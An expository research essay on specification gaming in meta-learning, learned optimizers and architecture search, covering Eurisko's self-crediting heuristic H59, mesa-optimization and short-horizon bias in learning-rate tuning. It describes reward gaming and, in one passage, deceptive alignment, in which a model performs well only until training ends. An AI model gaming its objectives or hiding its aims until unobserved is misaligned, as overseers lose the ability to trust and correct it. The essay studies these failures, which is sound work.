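# Specification gaming in meta-learning, learned optimizers and architecture search

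## Training in two loops and four ways it can go wrong

Researchers at DeepMind define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Most discussion of it concerns a single model in training, but it can also arise in programs that design the training itself. These programs search over learning rules, network architectures, starting weights or training recipes, test each candidate by training models with it, and keep whichever scores best. Researchers call this work meta-learning, learned optimization or neural architecture search.

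An early case comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976 into the early 1980s. Eurisko stored each concept as a record with named slots. The Worth slot held a rating between 0 and 1000, and the MyCreator slot held the name of the person or rule that first produced the concept. The program's rules of thumb, or heuristics, were records of the same kind, so Eurisko could apply heuristics to heuristics, make new ones and rate them. One of the first it made, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, as Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983). Lenat could not see what was so good about it until close monitoring showed that whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 entered its own name among the discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account that draws on interviews with Lenat, adds that the heuristic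 had no useful function.

The flaw was hard to repair. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, and so to any safeguard that Lenat might add. He settled on a small protected layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. (The source code, long unavailable, turned up in an archive of Stanford files in 2023, and a user has since run it, according to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.)

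### The inner loop and the outer loop

Eurisko worked on symbolic rules, but today's systems mostly train neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient of the loss measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An update rule uses the gradient to compute new weights, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. Under the simplest rule, gradient descent, each weight moves against its gradient, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the step. Adam, a common hand-designed rule, also uses running averages of past gradients.

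That cycle is the inner loop. People usually choose its learning rate, update rule, architecture and starting weights by training several times and comparing the results. In the outer loop, a program makes that comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the inner loop as adjusting weights over the examples of one task, and the outer loop as adjusting the training algorithm's settings over a set of tasks.

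With θ for whatever the outer loop controls, the two-level problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[L_\tau(w_T)\big],\qquad w_{t+1}=u\big(w_t,\ \nabla \ell_\tau(w_t);\ \theta\big),\quad t=0,\dots,T-1.$$

Here τ is a task drawn from some collection, w_t is the weights after t steps, ℓ is the loss that inner training follows, and u is the update rule. T is the horizon, the number of inner steps that count. The expression being minimized is the meta-objective. Its loss L may differ from ℓ. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019), whose notation this roughly follows, measures L on either the training data or separate validation data.

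Many projects count the loss at every step instead of only the last one. For example, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) sums the loss over the whole horizon. The choice affects what the search finds. The meta-objective for VeLO, a large learned optimizer from 2022, was only the final loss, and *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) cites this as the reason networks follow an unusual course while VeLO trains them.

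The meaning of θ depends on the system. In a learned optimizer, θ is the weights of a small network that replaces a rule such as Adam. Metz and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of 32 units and about a thousand parameters, and applied it separately to each weight of the model being trained. It receives the weight's value, its gradient, running averages of past gradients and the iteration number, and it outputs a direction and a step size.

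In architecture search θ is the architecture: which operations the network contains and how they connect. The update rule is usually an ordinary one, and θ acts by changing the function whose loss the inner loop lowers. White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write the problem as

$$\min_{a}\ L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(a),a\big)\quad\text{with}\quad w^*(a)=\arg\min_w L_{\text{train}}(w,a),$$

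where a is an architecture and w*(a) are its weights after complete training. This is the same two-level problem with the inner loop run to its end. One popular search space holds about 10^18 architectures.

Meta-trained networks are commonly set up in one of two ways. In the first, θ includes the starting point w_0, from which a few steps of gradient descent should be enough to learn a new task. *Optimization Encoders* (2026) uses this setup. It starts every sample from one shared representation and applies K gradient steps, so the outer objective depends on the path those steps take. In the second, the weights stay fixed after meta-training, and the network adapts through its internal memory as it gains experience of the new task. Here θ is the whole set of weights, w is the memory, and the update rule is the network's forward pass.

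### Why the outer loop works from cheap scores

Evaluating θ once requires an entire inner training run. If the outer loop uses gradients, it needs even more computation, because it must trace the influence of θ back through every inner step, a procedure called unrolling. *NoiseRater* (2026) reports that learning which noise samples are most useful in training an image generator takes roughly 3 extra GPU-hours of meta-training for each added inner step. Memory use rises too, since the computer has to keep the intermediate results of all the steps.

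Long unrolls are also unstable. Metz and colleagues show why with the smallest possible example, in which θ is just the learning rate of gradient descent. The outer gradient is then

$$\frac{d\ell(w_T)}{d\theta}=-\Big\langle g_T,\ \sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(I-\theta H_j)\Big)g_i\Big\rangle,$$

where g_i is the gradient at step i and H_j is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature, at step j. A change in the learning rate alters step i, and every later step multiplies the effect by another factor (I − θH). If those factors stretch some direction, the product can grow exponentially with T. Small changes in θ then produce very different trained networks, and the outer gradient becomes enormous.

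Designers therefore save computation. They can shorten the horizon, or keep it and estimate the outer gradient from short segments of the run, which is called truncation. They can also shrink the tasks. By Moudgil and colleagues' figures, VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, about ten times the computation behind GPT-3, while their own Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours. They used four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images, runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, and segments of 50 steps. They drew the run lengths evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half the runs ended before about step 450. Huang and colleagues find that meta-training also favours the early steps because each inner run normally restarts from random weights, which keeps rewarding performance on the opening stretch long after the optimizer has mastered it.

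With 10^18 candidates, nobody can train each one fully, so an architecture search uses what White and colleagues call a performance estimation strategy, a quick prediction of how good the trained network would be. The search might extrapolate from the first part of a training curve, or let similar architectures share weights. Any quick measure like this, used in place of the wanted result, is a proxy.

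A learned optimizer can still work well when its meta-training is limited in this way. Celo2 outperformed a tuned AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, on an image task of 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as Celo2's longest meta-training run. It also remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. But users have to tune its overall step size themselves. Its predecessor Celo, which also learned the step-size schedule, did not generalize to large tasks.

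### Four faults that look alike

A learner may score well in the search but perform worse than expected in use for any of four reasons. Each is followed by an invented example.

- (a) The poor solution is the true optimum of the meta-objective as written. A laboratory ranks training recipes by accuracy divided by training time. The winner trains for a tenth of a second and gives every picture the most common label.
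- (b) The outer loop misestimates its own objective. A search is meant to find the architecture with the best average accuracy over many random starts, but it trains each candidate only once. A mediocre network with a lucky start comes out on top.
- (c) The solution is good on the search tasks and poor elsewhere. An optimizer tuned on small image classifiers beats every rival there. On a language model its steps are too large and the loss climbs without limit.
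- (d) The inner learner has an objective of its own that differs from the one it was trained on. Meta-training rewards a trading agent for profit, in simulated markets where the busiest stock always earns most. The agent comes to choose its plans by trading volume, and in a new market it trades busily and loses money.

Only (a) is specification gaming in the strict sense. DeepMind's post attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. In its main example, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it when the red block's bottom face was high enough, but the robot turned the red block over instead. H59 also belongs in (a), because Eurisko's bookkeeping did raise the worth of a heuristic credited with other rules' discoveries.

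Whose intention counts can be less obvious, because the same design can be a success by one party's intention and gaming by another's. Lenat also used Eurisko to design fleets for a war game called Traveller, in which a hit on the crew cut it to the largest power of ten below its current size. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wanted to win the tournament and was content with the design, but the organizers had wanted plausible fleets and changed the rules.

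Better estimates fix a misestimated objective, whereas a stronger search finds the loophole in a badly written objective more reliably. Metz and colleagues demonstrated misestimation clearly by letting an outer loop adjust Adam's learning rate for a small digit classifier, starting near the best value. With very short truncations, the outer loop lowered the rate and made its own outer loss worse, because the summed gradients from the segments pointed against the true gradient. The objective did not favour this outcome on any reading. Newer estimators, including the one used for Celo2, remove this bias while still working in segments.

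The distinction between (a) and (c) is less clear. DeepMind's post counts the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, and under that broad definition a narrow set of search tasks is itself a misspecified objective. In the formula, the problem is then in the distribution of τ instead of in L. The distinction is still useful because (a) requires a different score and (c) requires different tasks. Problem (c) is usually called meta-overfitting. VeLO, which failed to generalize to tasks beyond 600 million parameters, is a plausible example.

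### Objectives inside the learner

Only (d) concerns the learner's own goals, and it needs more precise terms. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The base optimizer is the training process that produces models, and its criterion is the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is a model produced this way that is itself an optimizer, and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. The behavioural objective is the one the system appears to pursue, judged only from what it does.

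For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search. A person searched through possible designs and found one that holds water. We can still assign the cap a behavioural objective, such as behaving like a bottle cap, but we learn nothing interesting from doing so. H59 seems similar. It raised its own rating, but nothing in Lenat's description suggests that it compared alternatives to find which would raise the rating most.

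Behaviour alone is often not enough to establish whether an agent has a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might wander aimlessly, which would be ordinary poor transfer. It might instead navigate efficiently to the red objects, in which case its skill has transferred but its apparent objective has not. Even this wouldn't prove that it has a mesa-objective, since a fixed habit of steering towards red could produce the same behaviour in simple mazes.

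We would therefore like a test that looks at the mechanism. Filan's post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which introduced the bottle cap example, argues against defining an optimizer by its effects. A liver raises its owner's bank balance, compared with having no liver, but it plainly isn't optimizing that balance. A reader replied that a real optimizer would achieve its goal across a much wider range of circumstances than a bottle cap can, including hostile ones. That seems a useful clue, but it is still a test of behaviour. In a later review of the post, Filan reported knowing of no definition that would let someone identify an optimizer from how it works internally.

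Hubinger and colleagues define the outer alignment problem as the gap between the base objective and the designers' intention, and the inner alignment problem as the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. These terms do not correspond to the outer and inner loops. For example, a badly written meta-objective is an outer alignment failure even if it shows up in the inner loop's behaviour.

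Not every learned optimizer is a mesa-optimizer. In meta-optimization, designers deliberately produce an optimizer, using an outer loop that shapes the training below it. Mesa-optimization happens when training on any task finds a model that runs a search because searching helps with the task. The word *mesa* was proposed as the opposite of *meta*, which is Greek for above. Celo2's update rule is a product of meta-optimization, and the loss it lowers reaches it from outside, through the gradients. A network that adapts to new tasks through its own memory is harder to classify, and Hubinger and colleagues judged research on such networks the closest of any at the time to producing mesa-optimizers.

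## Three views of what the failures show

People who agree on the results of a failed meta-learning experiment can still disagree about what the failure shows. Some read it as an early sign that trained systems acquire objectives nobody gave them. Others think a badly chosen score, or a bad estimate of a good one, fully explains it. A third group asks which strategies the training setup allowed to succeed, and cares little about what goes on inside the learner. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Those who worry about inner objectives are mostly predicting what more capable systems will do, while the engineers who blame their measurements are talking about systems they have already built.

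### Inner objectives

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what training optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every trained model has a purpose, but only a mesa-optimizer has a goal. That goal is whatever internal objective happened to give good results on the training tasks, not one that a programmer wrote.

The mismatch matters because the outputs of a finished model no longer depend on the base objective. This may not affect scores on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, a model that searches for outputs that suit its own objective will still find them skilfully, but they will no longer be useful. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected brains for spreading genes but produced people who plan for other things and may decide to have no children. They warn that the analogy would not survive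 intense scrutiny, but think it goes some way to proving that such a mismatch can happen.

Hubinger argued on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts, that training can produce a model that searches because search is a fairly simple procedure that works in many situations. Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger agreed, but replied that two models can behave identically throughout training and differ afterwards. Their training scores would be the same, so which one emerged must depend on the training method's inductive biases, its tendencies to favour some kinds of solution over others. Hubinger thinks we can only reason about those biases if we know what an optimizer looks like inside.

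*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a companion text to the 2019 paper, is more guarded about existing models. Developers usually use far more computation to train a model than to run it, so it makes sense for training to do most of the optimizing and produce well-tuned heuristics. That stops working in games such as chess and Go, where nobody can work out good responses to every position in advance. The best programs for those games used hand-coded search during play. The pressure towards inner search should therefore be greatest where a model keeps encountering situations that training could not prepare it for.

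Meta-learning creates such situations on purpose. A network that gets a new task in every episode can't store the answer in its weights, so it has to work it out during the episode. Hubinger and colleagues point to two papers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions: *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, by Wang and colleagues, and *RL²*, by Duan and colleagues. Both teams claimed that their trained network ran a learning procedure of its own. Wang's team based this on the network's ability to handle widely varied environments without retraining for each one. If recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, can learn optimization procedures, then training might also produce planning that engineers have so far had to build in by hand.

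The most worrying version of the forecast is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer performs well during training only because good performance protects its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for it: the system's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, the system must have some model of the training process and what that process selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. Such a system would watch for signs that training was over, which could include running for longer than before. Learned optimizers often run for longer than in meta-training, but it's very hard to see how a rule as small as the one Metz and colleagues used could hold a model of its own training.

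The case also depends on the assumption that search is enough structure to produce a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge making this assumption and say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for such an objective.

### The dispute over learning that nobody planned

In 2020 AI safety researchers argued publicly over whether part of this forecast had already come true in meta-trained networks. They were responding to an account by Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, of work by Wang's team. The team had trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks, and the network kept improving at a new task even with its weights frozen. Botvinick described it as a surprise that one learning algorithm had produced another that no one had designed.

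Some researchers thought this was a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization, and they were alarmed by how few conditions it required. The system had a memory, it was trained with reinforcement learning, and its tasks resembled one another. Many future systems will meet those conditions. If those conditions are sufficient, as the team believed, inner learners will emerge whether or not anyone wants them.

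The critics replied that elementary theory predicts this result. Many of the tasks were bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The payoffs change from one episode to the next, so the agent can only do well by remembering the results of each option. Reinforcement learning is generally good at finding near-optimal policies for tasks this simple. Similarly, a network that plays the video game Pong uses the ball's position to decide where to move the paddle, but people would not describe this as the spontaneous emergence of a ball-tracking algorithm.

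A small calculation shows why both sides could describe the same network accurately. Suppose a slot machine's chance of paying out is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If s of the first n pulls have paid, the expected chance is

$$m_n=\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

After one more pull, with reward r equal to 1 or 0, it becomes

$$m_{n+1}=m_n+\frac{1}{n+3}\,(r-m_n).$$

The two formulas are the same calculation. The first counts past results, while the second looks like a learning algorithm that moves an estimate towards each new reward, with a learning rate that shrinks as evidence builds up. After three payouts in four pulls, both give an estimate of 4/6, and a failure on the fifth pull lowers it to 4/7. If the payoffs can drift, older results should count for less and the learning rate should stay higher. So a network with frozen weights can have a learning rate, and can even adjust it, by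 making good use of what it has observed.

These formulas contain no objective. The network still needs a way to pick a machine, and "pull the one with the higher estimate" could be a search over two options or a reflex. A much cruder habit, such as usually repeating whatever has paid best in the last ten tries, would also produce improvement within an episode. The defenders answered that these networks do better than that, and seem to track the quantities an ideal statistical reasoner would need. That is a good reply to the charge of crudeness, but it concerns the network's estimates of payoffs, which it could make without searching for anything.

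The critics then argued that if mesa-optimization requires weights that encode a search, behavioural experiments provide almost no evidence of it, because stored responses could produce the same behaviour. If it only requires learning without further changes to the weights, they argued, any system we would call intelligent must have it, so finding an instance should not change anyone's mind. The defenders' best counterexample was Duan's network, which learned to find its way through new mazes. It is hard to imagine how it could do so quickly and reliably without something like a search.

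I think the evidence favours the critics on the narrow point, and the inner-objective view's own definition of an optimizer leads to the same conclusion.

That definition concerns internal structure, so improvement after the weights are frozen cannot show whether a system meets it. One participant first called the result significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common in existing systems, but later called it only a small amount of evidence. The same person still came away expecting more trouble from inner objectives, reasoning that there is no sharp line between recognizing a familiar task and learning a new one, and that systems seem likely to keep moving towards learning new ones. As they do, their training constrains their behavior less.

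### Faulty measurement

The critics' argument removes one piece of evidence for inner objectives. The engineers who documented the failures make the direct case for blaming the measurements. They attribute the failures to the horizon, the estimator, the proxy or the choice of tasks, and make no claim about goals. For example, Metz and colleagues blamed short truncations, and Huang and colleagues blamed repeated restarts.

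Explanations of this kind are easy to check. For example, if short truncations cause a failure, longer ones should reduce it, and an engineer can test this in an afternoon on a small enough model. These explanations also work for systems that could not plausibly have goals, such as neural architectures.

There are also reasons to doubt that ordinary training favours inner search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training might instead select for control, in which a system repeatedly corrects its course without comparing whole plans. A thermostat does this by comparing the current temperature with the desired one. The essay allows an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Without shortcuts, search takes little extra computation by comparison, and training could favour it because it is simple. Randomized mazes are a natural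 test for a meta-trained agent, so this exception makes it harder to dismiss inner search in meta-learning altogether.

The measurement view is weakest when "the wrong tasks" is meant to explain every failure. For the imagined agent trained only in mazes with red doors, the narrow task set explains why it could go wrong, but not why it would head for red objects instead of wandering about. To explain that, we have to look at what the agent learned.

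### Incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) approaches the problem from the training setup, studying learners that can raise their scores by changing the data they will later receive. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The designers want only the better predictions, but both raise the score.

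An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour. Ordinary machine learning routinely relies on hidden incentives. For example, a model would score better on a test if it fitted itself to the test answers, so researchers hide that incentive by keeping the answers out of its training.

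The recommender's incentive to drive readers away may stay hidden for a similar reason. If each update depends only on the current prediction, it doesn't reflect what happens to the audience later. An outer loop that compares recommenders after many updates does include those later effects, and will favour the recommenders that ended up with an audience that was easy to predict. Krueger and colleagues found in simple simulations that adding an outer loop could completely change a learner's behaviour while the performance metric stayed the same. In one simulation, the learner's whole policy was a single number, which set the probability of choosing one action over another. A single number can't contain a search or a represented goal, so neither is necessary for this kind of change.

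One view is that performance metrics are incomplete specifications. A metric sets the goal, and the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how the system pursues it. People who hold this view care about how a system improves its score as well as how high the score is. Writing a penalty for every undesirable strategy is intractable in realistic settings. Hiding an incentive discourages a whole class of strategies, including ones the designer has never thought of, but it does not rule them out. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers' tastes may still change them by accident.

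*Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop version, said meta-learning could *create* a hidden incentive. In the 2020 paper's terms, the incentive was already present and meta-learning *reveals* it. The later wording seems better to me for the recommender, because readers who are easy to predict raise accuracy under any training method.

 
It also has a practical consequence: a team can introduce the problem by changing its training method, without touching the data or the score.

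The main difficulty is with the word "revealed", which refers to what a learner would do with enough capacity and training. The absence of a behaviour therefore does not show that its incentive is hidden, because the learner may be too small, the run may be too short, or the behaviour may have failed to appear by chance. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this, and made their tests extremely simple so that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. Tests on large systems do not provide the same assurance. The approach is also less useful once training has stopped and the learner is in new surroundings, which is the situation that concerns people who worry about inner objectives.

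### Questions that divide the views

Four questions bring out the differences. The table gives the answer that each view leads one to expect in a typical failure.

| Question | Inner objectives | Faulty measurement | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the bad solution the optimum as written, or a search error? | Possibly neither. The learner scored well because its objective agreed with the meta-objective on the search tasks. | One or the other, unless the tasks were too narrow. Correcting the fault removes the failure. | The optimum as written, reached by means the designers did not intend. A stronger outer loop makes it worse. |
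| Did the inner system learn at all? | Yes, and its skill carries over to new conditions. | Perhaps not. It may apply a fixed habit or recognize a familiar task. | Either is possible. The outer loop can select the behaviour directly. |
| Whose objective shows in its behaviour? | The learner's own, most clearly in unfamiliar conditions. | The meta-objective's on the search tasks, and often no coherent objective elsewhere. | The outer loop's, even if the inner loop trains for something else. |
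| Is an objective represented inside? | Yes, at least in capable learners that adapt as they run. | Probably not, and the explanation does not need one. | It makes no difference to the prediction. |

Engineers can often answer the question about the optimum without inspecting the learner's internals. They rescore both the bad solution and the one they wanted with a slow but accurate estimator. If the bad solution still scores higher, it is the better of the two under the objective as written. If it scores lower, the outer loop made an error. To find out whether the inner system learned, they can withhold the information that distinguishes the new task from the old ones. If the score hardly drops, the system was not using that information.

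Identifying which objective the behaviour reflects is harder, because it requires a task where the candidate objectives would lead to different actions, and on tasks like those in the search they usually lead to the same ones. The learner also has to remain competent on that task, since performing badly would only show poor transfer. A learner that competently pursued the outer loop's score would favour the incentive view, while one that competently pursued something neither loop rewarded would be much harder to explain without an inner objective.

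There may not always be a definite answer to whether a learner represents an objective internally. In his 2019 essay *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objects that the definition used by Hubinger and colleagues covers systems that select among possibilities but leaves out those that steer, like a thermostat. A steering system need not represent its objective explicitly. An observer may have to infer one from its behaviour, and several may fit, with no fact about which is correct. For a learner that does represent its objective, researchers could try altering the suspected representation. If the learner then pursued the altered objective as competently as the old one, that would be strong evidence that they had found the representation.

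## Why a short training horizon rewards the wrong learning rate

The simplest thing an outer loop can control is a learning rate. A single number has no goals of its own, so a bad choice must come from either the meta-objective or a mistake in optimizing it. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) separates these two causes. It shows that when the meta-objective covers only a short stretch of training, its true optimum can be a rate far too low for the full run, an effect it calls short-horizon bias. This is a clear example of fault (a), because a simplified version of the problem has an exact solution, which rules out a mistake in optimization.

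### A noisy bowl

In the simplified version, a bowl-shaped quadratic function replaces the network's loss. The bowl is steep in some directions and shallow in others, and h_i is its curvature in direction i. Real training computes each gradient from a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch, so the gradient is noisy. The model imitates this by moving the bottom of the bowl at random before each step, by an amount c_i with mean zero and variance σ_i². If w_i is the position relative to the true optimum, a step of gradient descent with learning rate α gives

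$$w_i\ \leftarrow\ w_i-\alpha h_i(w_i-c_i)=(1-\alpha h_i)\,w_i+\alpha h_i c_i.$$

Let A_i be the expected value of w_i², the squared distance from the optimum. Squaring the update and averaging over the noise gives

$$A_i\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha h_i)^2A_i+\alpha^2h_i^2\sigma_i^2,\qquad \text{excess loss}=\tfrac12\sum_i h_iA_i.$$

The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds new noise. At a constant learning rate, the two eventually balance at A_i = αh_iσ_i²/(2 − αh_i), and training can't get below this noise floor without lowering the rate.

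The model assumes that the noise and the curvature line up along the same directions, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is a real restriction. They defend the quadratic itself by pointing out that correcting for curvature can train networks in far fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent. This suggests that uneven curvature accounts for much of the difficulty of training.

### Two directions and two rates

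Two directions are enough to produce the bias. Suppose the steep one has h₁ = 1, σ₁² = 1 and A₁ = 1, and the shallow one has h₂ = 0.001, σ₂² = 0 and A₂ = 1000. Each initially contributes 0.5 to the excess loss. The table shows rounded results of the recursion for two learning rates.

| Training | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps at 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
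| 100 steps at 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 2,000 steps at 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 steps at 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 steps at 0.5, then 100 at 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

An outer loop that compares the two rates after 100 steps will pick 0.05. By then the steep direction has reached its noise floor at both rates, and the floor is much lower at 0.05. The higher rate has made ten times as much progress in the shallow direction, but that progress has reduced the loss by less than 0.05. The rate of 0.5 overtakes after about 430 steps and is well ahead by step 2,000.

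The last row of the table matters most in practice. A hundred steps at the low rate remove almost all of the noise left by the high rate, but the progress that the low rate fails to make in the shallow direction can't be made up quickly. It is therefore better to keep the rate high for most of the run and lower it at the end to reduce the noise. A score taken after 100 steps includes all of the noise but almost none of the benefit of slow progress in the shallow direction.

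The recursion gives the expected loss exactly, so 0.05 is the better of the two rates under the objective as written, and the result does not depend on a bad search. The choice does not carry over to longer runs, which also makes it look like meta-overfitting. Fixing the problem requires changing the score, because adding more 100-step tasks of the same kind would not help. If the model will only ever be trained for 100 steps, as in some few-shot learning, 0.05 is the right choice.

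### Why noise and uneven curvature both matter

In this example, removing either the noise or the difference in curvature makes the same learning rate best at both horizons. Without the noise, a rate of 0.5 does better from the first step onwards. With the noise but a curvature of 1 in both directions, a rate of 0.05 does better after both 100 and 2,000 steps.

Wu and colleagues prove a stronger result about schedules, in which the rate can change at every step. A greedy schedule always uses the rate that gives the lowest expected loss after the next step. With a single direction and no momentum, they prove that the greedy schedule is optimal for every horizon. Its rate is

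$$\alpha=\frac{A}{h\,(A+\sigma^2)},\qquad\text{which leaves}\qquad A'=\frac{A\,\sigma^2}{A+\sigma^2}.$$

The proof works because later results depend on the current state only through A. The value left after an optimal step is smaller whenever A is smaller, so a step that minimizes A now can't make later results worse. For the steep direction in the example, the greedy rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The result extends to any number of directions if they all have the same curvature and noise.

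With unequal directions, one number no longer describes the state, and two states with the same loss can have very different prospects. For plain gradient descent the greedy rate becomes

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_i h_i^2A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3\,(A_i+\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Error in direction i now counts in proportion to h_i² in the numerator, so a shallow direction has almost no influence even when most of the remaining loss lies there. In the two-direction example, the greedy rate starts at 0.5, falls below 0.05 within about 20 steps, and then continues towards 0.002. Over a run of 2,000 steps, it produces about as much total movement as 20 steps at 0.5. The final excess loss is about 0.49, higher than with either constant rate.

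The claim that noise is necessary needs more care than the claim about curvature. It rests on a 2015 result by Martens and Grosse about gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. On a noiseless quadratic, choosing both the rate and the momentum greedily is equivalent to conjugate gradient, a classical method that reaches the lowest loss any gradient-based method can at each step. In his 2022 lecture slides, *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization*, Grosse concludes that the bias arises only with both noise and uneven curvature.

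That is true when the outer loop can set both quantities freely at every step. When it has less freedom, a short horizon can lead to worse results even without noise. *Adaptive Gradient Geometry with Memory* (2026) studies an optimizer that must choose among prescribed directions, and points out that a two-step search is not guaranteed to give the best long-run result, even with an exact model of the future.

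### The tests on larger problems

Wu and colleagues then computed learning rate and momentum schedules for a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions of very different curvatures and a horizon of 250 steps. The greedy schedule ended with a loss of 63.86, the best constant settings with 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 with 4.25. The optimized schedule hardly reduced the loss along the 50 steepest directions at first. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps while the loss along the shallow directions fell, then lowered the rate, and the total loss dropped sharply. Without the noise, the greedy and optimized schedules matched.

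This test needed a ceiling on the learning rate so that no direction's loss could rise above its starting value. Without one, the optimized schedule let the loss grow enormous partway through, and a real network would have become unstable. Lengthening the horizon had fixed one fault in the objective but exposed another, because the objective counted only the loss at step 250 and did not penalize the growth before it.

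For their first neural-network experiment they trained a small classifier on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. It had two hidden layers of 100 units. The outer loop controlled a decaying schedule,

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\alpha_0}{(1+t/K)^{\beta}},\qquad K=5000,$$

by adjusting the initial rate α₀ and the exponent β, which sets how quickly the rate falls. Every run began from a network that had already had 50 steps of training, because the first few steps behave differently. The researchers compared horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best β for the shortest horizon was more than a hundred times the best β for the longest. They then trained a network for 20,000 steps with each schedule. The training loss under the 100-step schedule ended more than a thousand times as high as under the 20,000-step one. Differences in classification error were less dramatic, although the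 100-step network was badly undertrained and the 1,000-step one was noticeably worse on test images than the networks with longer horizons.

The formula for the schedule probably explains part of this gap. With K fixed at 5,000, the rate can only change much within 100 steps if β is very large. For example, β = 35 halves the rate over the first 100 steps, but by step 20,000 it has divided the rate by more than 10²⁴. So the experiment measures both the preference for a falling rate at short horizons and the effect of extending the resulting curve far beyond the steps that the outer loop scored.

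In a second experiment, which does not have this problem, the outer loop adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training, looking five steps ahead each time from the network's current weights. Wu and colleagues tried this on the digit classifier and on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Whatever the initial learning rate, the outer loop quickly cut it to a very small value, and training progressed very slowly. After 25,000 steps they stopped the adaptation and trained for another 25,000 steps with a steadily decaying rate. The adapted runs did far worse than runs with a fixed rate tuned by hand. Across all their experiments, they reported that the learning rate was off by several orders of magnitude, even with a horizon of 100 steps, which was typical of research in the area at the time.

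### A better outer loop makes it worse

Wu and colleagues designed their experiments to rule out a poor search as the cause of the low learning rates. They tuned only two quantities at a time and computed the outer gradients exactly for each simulated run. In the digit experiment they made 5,000 outer updates, and for horizons of up to 5,000 steps, searches from different starting points appeared to converge on the global optimum. The search worked poorly at 20,000 steps, so for that horizon they used the best schedule from a map of sampled settings. In the second experiment they made 100 outer updates for every 10 steps of training, which takes far more computation than would be practical.

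In some early trials, a weaker outer loop left the settings stuck in a region where training happened to go well. "Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization" (2018) warns against relying on such luck, because any improvement in the outer loop would then make the trained network worse. Adjusting the outer loop until the results looked good would be an indirect way of tuning the learning rate by hand. Grosse, one of the paper's authors, later told students that some papers had mistakenly reported success with this kind of method because their experiments had not optimized the meta-objective well enough.

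That a more thorough search did worse is strong evidence that the objective itself is at fault.

### When a short horizon favours high rates

A short horizon can also favor a learning rate that is too large. In the two-direction example, the rate of 0.5 is ahead for the first 11 steps, because the steep direction starts well above its noise floor and larger steps bring it down faster. An outer loop that compared the rates after 10 steps would pick 0.5, but after 100 steps it would pick 0.05. If the outer loop can choose any constant rate, the best one changes with the horizon as follows.

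| Horizon in steps | Best constant rate | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 2,000 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 20,000 | 0.11 | 0.035 |

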